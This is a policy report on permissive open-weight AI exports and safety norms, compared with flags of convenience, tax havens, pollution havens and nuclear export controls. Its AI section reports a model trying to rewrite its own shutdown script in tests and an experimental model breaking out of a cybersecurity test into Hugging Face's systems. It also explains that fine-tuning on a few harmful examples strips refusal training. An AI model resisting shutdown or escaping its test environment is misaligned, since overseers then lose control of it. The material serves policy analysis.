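# Permissive AI Model Exports and Their Effect on Safety Norms

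## What a permissive AI export is

A permissive AI export is an AI model that a company or state supplies to users abroad with fewer safeguards or conditions of use than its leading rivals apply. A safeguard here means any measure meant to prevent harmful use, such as filters, customer checks, terms of use, and training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Most of the public argument about such exports since 2025 has concerned Chinese companies, which publish many capable models for free download. American, French and Emirati developers also publish models, and a model can be permissive regardless of who makes it.

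Permissive AI exports raise the concern that a supplier could win customers by imposing fewer conditions on them, which may pressure its competitors to do the same. A safety rule in one country may also achieve little once users can get an unrestricted model from another. A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts business through weaker rules while people elsewhere feel the effects; ship registries and tax havens are familiar examples. Whether AI can have havens in the same sense depends a good deal on where a model's safeguards are located.

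### Weights and services

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called the model's weights. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model. Training is very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, regard this as an overstatement because many developers withhold the training data or full code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

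A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Users send it text over the internet, through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software use the model. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and cut customers off.

A company can offer the same model both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers both, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An American cloud company can take those weights and sell access to them with its own filters, so the user gets a Chinese model from an American provider. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes a model's nationality even harder to define. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, as Meinhardt,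 Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek*.

### What travels with the file

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so a downloaded model refuses the same requests on a private server as it does in the developer's own app, until somebody changes it. Open-weight and closed models can both have such training, but users can remove it much more easily from an open-weight one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, explains that a small number of harmful training examples can undo the refusals, and that the model will write those examples if prompted. One skilled team can then upload the altered copy for everybody else. Users have altered thousands of text models specifically to disable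 safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The largest models need hardware and expertise that few hobbyists have, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

A sturdier option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't restore knowledge the model never had. Results so far are mixed. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did little. Filtering out hacking knowledge looks harder still, because attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. Even when filtering works, a user can still give the model the missing document.

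Filters around the model stay on the provider's servers. Some developers publish a filter program with the weights, but whoever runs the model can turn it off. Filters can make a large difference. In the tests behind Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

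Once people can download a model, its developer also loses the ability to check customers, monitor use and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosted models are not fully protected either. Some providers let customers train them further on their own data, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the guardrails.

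The licence text travels with the model file but loses most of its force. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, a list of things users must not do. The common licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from ordinary software. Chae, Kim and colleagues read Apache's terms as granting rights so broad and unconditional that they leave no legal room to ban particular uses.

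When a developer's licence does ban certain uses, the ban tends to disappear as others reuse the model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software repositories using models with use-restricting licences kept the licences' obligations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, also found licences drifting towards fewer restrictions as users modified and republished the models. No developer was known to have gone to court over responsible-use terms when *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) came out. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that these licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, but that private companies will probably comply anyway for fear of the legal risk. The terms are unlikely to deter criminals such as ransomware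 gangs.

### Four things people call permissive

Arguments about permissive AI often go wrong because people use the word for different things.

Some use "permissive" to mean only that a model's weights are public. By that definition, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States are both permissive suppliers. But Meta's licence for Llama prohibits some uses, including military ones. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the model was used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

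Lawyers and software developers usually use "permissive" to describe a licence with few conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, both of which allow almost anything. The conditions in AI licences may have nothing to do with harm. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, added a condition to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model that requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit Moonshot. This makes Kimi K2's licence stricter than R1's but doesn't make the model safer. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen that neither the licence nor the model's documentation mentions, and Chae and colleagues doubt that the policy is compatible with the licence.

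Safety researchers more often use "permissive" to mean that a model refuses little. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes a case from the summer of 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first used commercial American models to study the attack, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. How much a model refuses depends on the subject, and one that analyses malware may still refuse a question about Chinese politics. Chinese developers have to meet state content rules before they can offer a model at home, and Meinhardt and colleagues see a real potential for the preferences behind those rules to reach users elsewhere.

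A closed American model can also offer low refusal rates. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the US military sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told Biddle to disregard the confirmation.

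Finally, a supplier may set no limits on what a customer does with a model, regardless of what the model itself refuses. The Pentagon wanted something close to this from Anthropic. When the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon began testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). This was a domestic sale to an unusual customer, but a supplier could offer a foreign ministry the same terms, even for a model with no public weights, no public licence and strict filters for everyone else. Conversely, a developer can publish a model's weights under the MIT licence even if the model refuses many requests as shipped.

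### From a looser product to looser rules

For permissive exports to succeed as a strategy and damage safety norms in the process, several things have to be true together:

1. The exported model really does have weaker safeguards than its rivals.
2. Buyers choose it for that reason.
3. Its share of use grows as a result.
4. Other companies or governments then loosen their own rules, or find that users get around them.

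Testers can check the claim about safeguards by giving a range of models the same harmful requests and the same attempts at trickery, then comparing the responses. But comparing a downloaded Chinese model without filters to an American service with them mostly measures the difference between downloading and hosting. A fair test would compare DeepSeek's downloadable model with another, such as gpt-oss or one of Mistral's models, after tampering with both in the same way. Testers also need to consider marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to what people can already easily get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues criticize most current evaluations for not making this comparison systematically.

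Buyers' motives are harder to pin down. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the appeal of DeepSeek's models to their being free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough. A company that likes the MIT licence may just want legal certainty. In the Hugging Face episode, refusals did drive the choice, but that is a single case, and the user was defending itself. Surveys of buyers' reasons would help, as would records of customers who left a provider after it tightened its rules. The altered copies of open-weight models offer a better test. They are free, like the originals, and differ mainly in refusing less, so if many users want low refusal for its own sake, these copies should make up a substantial share of downloads.

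Researchers can estimate a model's market share by counting its downloads, the modified versions that other people build on it, or its share of the text processed on a platform, called token share (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Each count is partial because no central source records all use of a model that people run on their own machines. It is also hard to tell whether looser licences increase use. Alibaba had limited some versions of its 2024 Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Their 2025 successors, Qwen3 and R1, had much looser licences but were also more capable, so either change could explain any later rise in use. A developer that loosened the terms of an existing model without improving it would provide much better evidence.

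A permissive export may also lead others to loosen their rules. The date of a change, the stated reason and whether it was already under way help show whether the export influenced it. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, released open weights in June 2025, and OpenAI followed in August with its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Meinhardt and colleagues think that DeepSeek's success probably played a pivotal role in the American shift towards open models, but note that some of the changes had begun earlier. Convergence, the movement of different suppliers' rules towards one level, can also make rules stricter. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights in 2026, a precaution one would expect from a stricter supplier.

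A relative threshold is a safety rule that measures a model against what rivals have released instead of against a fixed level of danger. DeepSeek included one in a policy summary it posted in December 2026, saying it compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones. Under such a rule, every powerful release by a competitor raises the level that counts as normal, so the rule loosens without anyone amending it.

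Bypass means avoiding a restriction by using a model to which it does not apply, and it requires much less than the full sequence. If several developers restrict a dangerous capability and one releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to that model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this risk for standard-setters. The released model doesn't have to be popular, as long as it is good enough and the people who want it can run it. The best evidence of bypass would be incident reports in which attackers moved to an unrestricted model after a stricter one blocked their requests. Market-share figures could establish whether permissiveness attracts customers, but they would provide almost no evidence about bypass.

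### Why a download counts

This report counts a model download as an export when a supplier in one country provides a working product to a user in another, even though downloads are usually free, are not declared at customs and do not appear in trade statistics. For example, Qwen3 is best described as an import to Singapore, whose national AI programme decided to build its flagship language model on it. Suppliers also hope for a return, since users of a free model may later buy cloud services or other products from its maker. How export-control law treats published weights is a narrower question.

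The lack of a border post does matter for enforcement, because most attempts to contain a permissive supplier need a chokepoint, a place that goods or users must pass through and where a stricter authority can enforce its rules. Without one, critics can argue that a restriction is pointless because the same thing is available from another country, an argument known as foreign availability. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a version of this argument when he told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

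The provider of a hosted model is a chokepoint for its use. With open weights, the possible chokepoints are the sites that distribute them, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese ModelScope, and the cloud companies that run large models for people without the hardware. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms and the businesses that deploy the models as the main means of control left after release, though they concede that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Someone who already has the weights and the hardware to run them doesn't need any of these platforms or businesses.

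## Shipping registries, tax havens and polluting industry, 1920s to 2026

For at least a century, governments have used weak rules to attract businesses that can move, and scholars disagree about where this leads. Some argue that it starts a race to the bottom. If a company can choose which country's rules apply to it, any government that wants its fees or jobs has a reason to demand slightly less than its neighbours, which then have a reason to lower their own requirements. In 1933 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote of American states competing to charter companies: "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity."

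David Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can also lead to stricter rules. His best-known example is car exhaust. California set tighter limits than other American states, and carmakers met them to keep selling there. They then had less reason to fight the same limits elsewhere, and other states adopted them. This "California effect" requires a market too important for sellers to give up and an authority that can keep non-compliant goods out of it. It is weaker for rules about how goods are made, because an inspector at the border can test a car's exhaust but can't inspect the factory that made it.

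The legal scholar Anu Bradford added another condition in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), which is that making one version for everybody has to be cheaper than making several. A company that can easily sell a strict version in strict markets and a lax version elsewhere has no reason to raise its standards everywhere.

### How Panama and Liberia won the world's ships

Every merchant ship has a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for certifying its safety, regulating its crew and taxing it. An open registry accepts ships from owners of any nationality, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. *Open registers* (Montero Llácer, 2003) traces the use of foreign flags back to British ships that flew the Spanish flag to trade in the West Indies in the 1500s. Panama turned the practice into a permanent business with a 1925 law that opened its registry to all owners.

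The first shipowners to use Panama's register were mostly American. A US law of 1915 had limited seamen's working hours and set standards for their food and language skills, which made American ships expensive to run. In 1922 W. L. Comyn, a manager at a San Francisco shipping company, told the *New York Herald* that the main advantage of Panama's register was that "engines and hull inspections are not so strict". He could also hire German officers and a Chinese crew on Japanese wages. That year the US government's Shipping Board let Averell Harriman's company move two large passenger liners to the register, because it reasoned that Panama had no ambition to compete with the United States in trade or naval power.

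Panama's registry had 14 ships and 0.13% of the world's tonnage in 1924. By 1939 its share was 2.4%. Standard Oil of New Jersey moved 25 tankers there in 1935. Greek owners switched to Panama's flag to escape new hiring and social security rules at home, since the change could cut a ship's crew from 62 to 22. Liberia opened a rival registry in 1948, also with close American ties, and overtook Panama in 1955. By 1979 the two flags together covered a quarter of the world's gross tonnage.

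Open registries attracted shipowners partly through lax safety and partly through cheap labour and low tax, and the records don't separate these motives well. Owners who wanted only cheap crews also got lax inspections. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020*, operating costs are 12 to 27% lower under open registries than under traditional ones, mostly because of savings on crews. Registration costs 30 to 50% less than in North America and Western Europe.

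The strategy succeeded in winning market share. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) puts the world fleet at 2.5 billion deadweight tons, the weight that ships can carry, at the start of 2026. Liberia had 447 million of them, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, about 45% in total. Trade unions tried to stop the practice with boycotts in the late 1940s, and a 1986 United Nations convention would have required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag. The convention never entered into force, and more countries opened registries after 1986.

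### From the tanker wrecks to port inspection

In 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-flagged tanker carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall, causing the largest oil spill until then. *50 years working together against oil pollution from ships*, by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, describes the spill as the catalyst for today's pollution rules. It also led governments to create international funds to compensate victims of spills. The wreck is weaker evidence against flags of convenience than its fame suggests, because *Shipboard Management* notes that nobody found any defect in the ship's hull or machinery.

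The Amoco Cadiz is a better example. This tanker, also Liberian-flagged, lost its steering off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled more than 220,000 tons of oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* lists poor monitoring of the ship's condition and an inadequately trained crew among the causes, both of which a flag state is supposed to supervise. Several European maritime authorities had just agreed on a modest scheme to check seafarers' living and working conditions. The public outcry pushed them to adopt a much broader one, and in January 1982 fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU).

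The signatories of the Paris Memorandum agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports under existing safety, pollution and labour conventions, rather than try to change how Panama or Liberia registered ships. The amended text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* commits them to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that have not joined a convention. A registry therefore gains little from its country's refusal to sign a treaty if its customers want to visit Europe. The preamble also mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. A port with lenient inspectors could take business from its neighbours and push them to relax their own inspections.

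Inspectors choose ships by risk, based on factors such as age, type, flag and past record. Low-risk ships are due for inspection every third year, standard ones every year and high-risk ones every six months, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*. Registering under a flag with a good record can therefore save shipowners time in port. The authorities share their results in a database, so no country has to inspect every ship. In the early years each country aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited it. Together these inspections covered 85 to 95% of ships in the region, because most ships call at several ports.

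If an inspector finds something clearly hazardous, the ship normally stays in port until the owner has fixed it. The owner pays for the inspection and can appeal, but an appeal doesn't release the ship. Detention is a heavy penalty, even without a fine, for a vessel that earns money only while moving.

The Paris MoU began naming flags with poor records in the early 1990s and individual ships in 1994. Its first lists named flags with above-average detention rates, so a bad flag could leave the list if the others got worse. The current white, grey and black lists compare detention rates with a fixed norm of 7%, with a margin for chance. A ship can also lose access to the region's ports after more than two detentions in 36 months if its flag is on the black list, or in 24 months if its flag is on the grey list. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second 12 and the third 24, and the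 fourth is permanent, according to Baird Maritime's *New port inspection regime for 2011*.

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions (a rate of 4.18%) and 19 bans by members in 2025. The Paris MoU's *1997 Annual Report* gives 1,837 detentions in 16,381 inspections for 1995, or 11.2%. Starting the comparison in 1995 exaggerates the improvement, however, because the rate was only 3.7% in 1991. Ships are very unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in four years, so inspectors had probably become stricter and better at picking out bad ships. The detention rate therefore depends on how inspectors work as well as on the condition of the ships.

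Comparing flags over time avoids some of this. The percentages below are detentions divided by inspections, calculated using the counts in the two annual reports.

| Flag | 1995–97 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 29.8% | 3.8% |
| Malta | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Panama | 12.3% | 5.9% |
| Cyprus | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| Liberia | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Marshall Islands | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| All flags | 10.5% | about 4% |

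Malta, Cyprus and Turkey improved far more than the average. Malta and Cyprus also joined the European Union in 2004 and the Paris MoU in 2006, so port inspection can't explain all of the improvement. Liberia, one of the world's largest open registries, was already much better than average in the 1990s, so an open registry need not be dangerous. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, now gives the five largest open registries at most one negative mark out of 19. The chamber has an interest in these ratings because many of its members' ships fly those flags, but the official port figures are consistent with them.

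The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre reaches a similar conclusion in *Flagging Standards*. Open registration can encourage states to compete by loosening their rules, but states, international organisations and private groups can offset the advantage of lax rules by acting together to exclude low-standard ships. This has raised safety standards but done less for wages, because the conventions set only minimum conditions for crews, and owners who meet them can still hire cheaply.

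### When exclusion is worth fearing

Suppose a registry, or any other supplier, wins business worth E by keeping weak rules. Let S be its business in markets with strict rules, and p the chance that those markets shut it out because of its weak rules. The expected loss from laxity is p × S, so the supplier does better by staying lax as long as

E > p × S

If E = 20 and S = 100, a 0.1 chance of exclusion gives an expected loss of 10, which is less than E, so the supplier stays lax. At 0.3 the expected loss is 30, so it tightens its rules. The tipping point is E divided by S, or 0.2. If more strict markets join in and S rises to 200, the tipping point falls to 0.1. A group of countries can therefore change a supplier's behaviour when one country could not, even if none of them inspects any harder. Hosting sites and cloud companies would have to carry out the exclusion for AI models.

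The formula simplifies a lot by assuming that a supplier cares only about expected income and loses all its strict-market business if excluded. It also assumes Bradford's condition, that the supplier can't divide its product. A shipowner with a large fleet can send the good ships to Rotterdam and keep the bad ones on routes with few inspections, so S is never at risk.

In October 1989 the White House announced that ships flying Panama's flag would be barred from American ports starting the following February. The reason was a political conflict with Panama's government, not safety. The United States invaded Panama in December and the ban never took effect, but by April 1990 the register had lost about 9 million tons, nearly a fifth of its fleet, as Montero Llácer recounts. Rival registries had offered to waive fees for owners who switched. Panama recovered the tonnage in 1991. Shipowners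 seem willing to leave a flag within months if they expect it to shut them out of a large market.

A registry can also give up some business to protect the rest. According to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three*, Panama regained its place on the Paris white list partly by screening new ships more strictly and inspecting its fleet better. It lost about 5% of its tonnage over the same period, though it is unclear how much of that loss came from the stricter screening. Panama had 338 detentions in 2023–25, close to the limit of 369 for remaining on the list.

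The threat does not work on the "shadow fleet" of tankers, many of them old, that carry oil in breach of sanctions. The fleet grew after Western countries restricted Russian oil exports in 2022. A ship in this trade has already given up most of its legitimate business in strict markets, so its S is close to zero and no realistic value of p will deter it. These ships change flags often, which has made small registries such as Gabon's more important since 2022. Some use false flags, meaning they claim a registration they don't have.

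The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships escape its inspections by passing along its members' coasts without calling at a port. The IMO is working on guidelines for ship registration, partly to deal with fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes them as non-mandatory.

The detention rate has also risen among ships that do enter port, from 2.94% in 2020 to 4.18% in 2025. Shadow fleet ships that never enter port can't explain this increase, because port inspections don't include them. The Paris MoU looked for a particular type of defect behind the increase and didn't find one. By contrast, the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records a falling detention rate in a year with a record 35,546 inspections.

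### A floor under company tax

Profits are easier to move than ships. A multinational can place a patent in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it, which shifts profit there while the staff and factories stay where they are. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), by the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, estimated the scale of this shifting by comparing companies' profits with the wages they paid. Foreign-owned companies in tax havens were far more profitable per dollar of wages than local ones, while in high-tax countries they were less profitable. The paper estimated that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they make outside their home countries to havens.

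Meanwhile, by the same economists' count, the average statutory rate of company tax worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. This looks like the race to the bottom that Brandeis described, although the average stayed well above zero. Many governments removed exemptions while they cut rates, so revenue held up better than rates did.

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. When a haven taxes a group's profits at less than 15%, the agreement lets other countries collect the difference, so it didn't depend on persuading havens to raise their rates.

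Suppose a group earns 100 million euros in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays 5 million there, 10 million less than the 15% minimum. The haven can collect the missing 10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it. If that country has no such rule, other countries where the group operates can collect it by taxing the group's subsidiaries there more. The group pays 15 million in each case, and the haven's 5% rate affects only which treasury gets the difference.

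The global minimum tax changes E rather than p. A low rate no longer attracts the business, so nobody needs to threaten the haven. Bermuda, which had no company income tax, introduced one at 15% for large groups from 2025. The rules leave gaps. They exempt smaller companies and part of the profit linked to real staff and equipment, and a group whose home rate is 25% still saves money by moving profit to a place that charges 15%. Governments can also compete through subsidies and certain tax credits, which the rules treat more favorably than a low rate.

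The biggest gap in the agreement is political, since the United States never adopted it. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the top-up rules to American companies. That June, the G7 finance ministers agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the two rules that let other countries collect the missing tax, and Congress then dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD approved the exemption in January 2026.

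American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes where a haven has introduced them. They also pay an American minimum tax on foreign income, but its floor is slightly below 15% and it averages income across countries, so high taxes paid in Germany can make up for low taxes in a haven. A haven that repeals its domestic top-up could therefore offer American groups a tax saving again. The exemption covers the companies for which the floor mattered most, since American multinationals shift about twice as much profit, relative to their foreign earnings, as others do, by Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman's estimate. The United States had similarly helped its shipowners move to a lenient flag in 1922.

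### Whether polluting industry moves

Factories are much harder to relocate than flags or profits. For years economists found little support for the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that polluting industry moves to countries with weak environmental rules. Adam Jaffe, Steven Peterson, Paul Portney and Robert Stavins reviewed the American evidence in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and found that most estimated effects were small, statistically insignificant or dependent on the method used.

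Later work found that regulation did affect trade. Simple comparisons can mislead because industries differ in many ways besides regulation, and some that face strict rules stay put for other reasons. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor followed changes within 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. For the average industry, regulation accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade.

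Rema Hanna's company-level study, *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), found that multinationals subject to tighter American clean air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They did not favour developing countries, which does not fit the usual account of poor countries attracting industry by letting it pollute. For greenhouse gases, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) that countries with binding emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8% more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without targets.

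Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier suggested in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that the effects aren't larger because pollution control is a small part of most industries' costs, and the industries where it is a large part tend to be the least mobile. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), found that strict rules can measurably harm trade and jobs in the short run, mostly in energy-intensive and polluting sectors. But these effects are small compared with the other factors that decide where companies invest, so E in the inequality is usually small.

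None of these estimates shows that governments weakened their rules in response, which a race to the bottom also requires. David Wheeler tested this indirectly in *Racing to the Bottom?* (2001). He reasoned that a real race would worsen air quality in the countries that attracted the most investment. But fine particle pollution was falling in major cities of China, Brazil and Mexico, as it was in the United States. This is evidence against a dominant race to the bottom, but it can't rule out a weaker one, because growing incomes and public pressure may have outweighed any temptation to relax the rules.

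Averages can also hide serious harm in one industry. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022) that airborne lead fell sharply near the American plants, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and Mexican recycling plants increased production. Babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants were then in worse health than babies born slightly farther away, while the American limit stayed in force.

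## Nuclear technology, encryption, armed drones and spyware, 1974 to 2025

Strategic technology is technology that buyers can use for war, espionage or repression as well as for ordinary purposes. Governments restrict its export for that reason, but companies in other countries have often sold what a stricter government refused. European port inspectors could detain a substandard ship whenever it arrived, but a nuclear plant or a drone stays in the country that bought it, so export restrictions mostly have to work before the sale.

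### "If we don't sell it, somebody else will"

Companies and officials who oppose an export restriction usually argue that buyers can get similar goods from other countries, which is known as foreign availability. The Export Administration Act of 1979 once required the Commerce Department to assess whether foreign suppliers offered goods of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make an American control ineffective. If they did, the government normally had to drop the control or persuade the suppliers' governments to adopt it.

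People who make the argument tend to show that a substitute exists and say little about how good it is. Suppose a refused buyer has a chance *a* of finding another supplier, and the substitute does a fraction *q* of what the original would have done. On average the buyer gets *a* × *q* of what it wanted, so the refusal denies it the rest:

capability denied = 1 − *a* × *q*

If *a* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, the refusal still denies the buyer 55% of the capability. The argument is decisive only when both numbers are close to 1. Even then, a refusal may delay the buyer or make it pay more. Suppliers can also lower *a* by agreeing to refuse together.

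Officials sometimes justify exporting a technology on the grounds that buyers could get it from another country. In late 1974, State Department officials wanted the United States to lead in supplying nuclear reactors because another country might not impose equally strict conditions, according to Indian diplomatic papers cited in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar 2019).

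### Nuclear plants for Brazil and Pakistan

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make uranium for bombs, and a reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Selling a reactor with either plant is therefore much more dangerous than selling a reactor alone. In nuclear trade, "safeguards" are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They may cover only the imported equipment or, if they are "full-scope", every nuclear facility in the country.

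India gained a great deal from competition between nuclear suppliers. In the 1950s, Indian officials told each Western country just enough about its rivals' offers to make it improve its own, according to Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Britain offered India a better reactor design than France had, along with more control over the technology. Canada sold India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it, which some reactors need to run. India refused to put its imported plants under international safeguards. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976*.

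Washington now wanted all suppliers to hold back enrichment and reprocessing plants, but West Germany and France were unwilling. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to build eight reactors in Brazil and to supply enrichment and reprocessing technology. The agreement, worth about 12 billion marks, was the largest export order in West German history. The State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* records that West German officials had told the Americans that Brazil would not buy the reactors without the enrichment and reprocessing technology. This is unusually direct evidence that easier terms won a sale, although the sellers had an interest in presenting it that way. Cheap credit also helped. Gall (1976) reports that five banks lent $1 billion for the first two power stations at concessionary interest rates.

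France had contracts to build reprocessing plants in Pakistan and South Korea. Its share of the nuclear plants exported to non-communist countries rose from 5.5% in 1965–69 to 18% in 1975–79, and West Germany's rose from 7.5% to 20%. Sarkar's account suggests several reasons for this growth besides lax terms. West German manufacturers faced protests at home and worked harder to sell abroad, and they offered finance and training with their reactors. The United States had damaged its reputation as a supplier in July 1974, when it stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign customers.

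The Americans first tried to agree on common rules with other exporters. A committee of exporters already had a list of equipment that should trigger safeguards, but France did not belong to it, and American officials worried that other members would ignore the list if France undercut them. In 1975 Kissinger brought France, West Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union into what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. To get France in, he promised that the group would decide everything by consensus, so the most reluctant member set the level of the rules. The members promised restraint in selling sensitive plants and agreed to consult each other, but France blocked a requirement for full-scope safeguards. Contracts already signed remained a matter for private talks.

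The Americans also offered France favours. In 1976 Kissinger recommended an exception to US policy so that an American company could sell France a supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme. He told President Ford that this could make the French more cooperative on nuclear exports. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and it abandoned the Pakistani contract in 1978. West Germany stopped new sales in June 1977 but kept its contract with Brazil.

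Sarkar gives several reasons why France was easier to persuade than West Germany. The French government controlled its nuclear industry, while West Germany had several companies with allies in the economics and research ministries. France could also offer to reprocess foreign customers' fuel in its own plants, and West Germany had no comparable service to sell. Reprocessing at home let France keep the business without handing over a plant, much as an AI company can sell access to a hosted model without publishing the weights.

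Each supplier had been able to justify its sale by pointing to another supplier. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) reports that Kissinger feared "Paris would step in" if the Brazilian agreement collapsed. In late 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was still warning that Brazil might turn to the United States or France, although France had announced almost a year earlier that it would sell no more reprocessing plants.

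The most effective restraint came from the Netherlands and Britain, which had developed gas centrifuges for enriching uranium jointly with West Germany through a company called Urenco. Brazil wanted the centrifuges, but each partner could veto an export, and the Dutch and British refused. Brazil had to accept the jet nozzle, an experimental enrichment process that still has no proven commercial use. West German companies and their successors completed one of the eight planned reactors.

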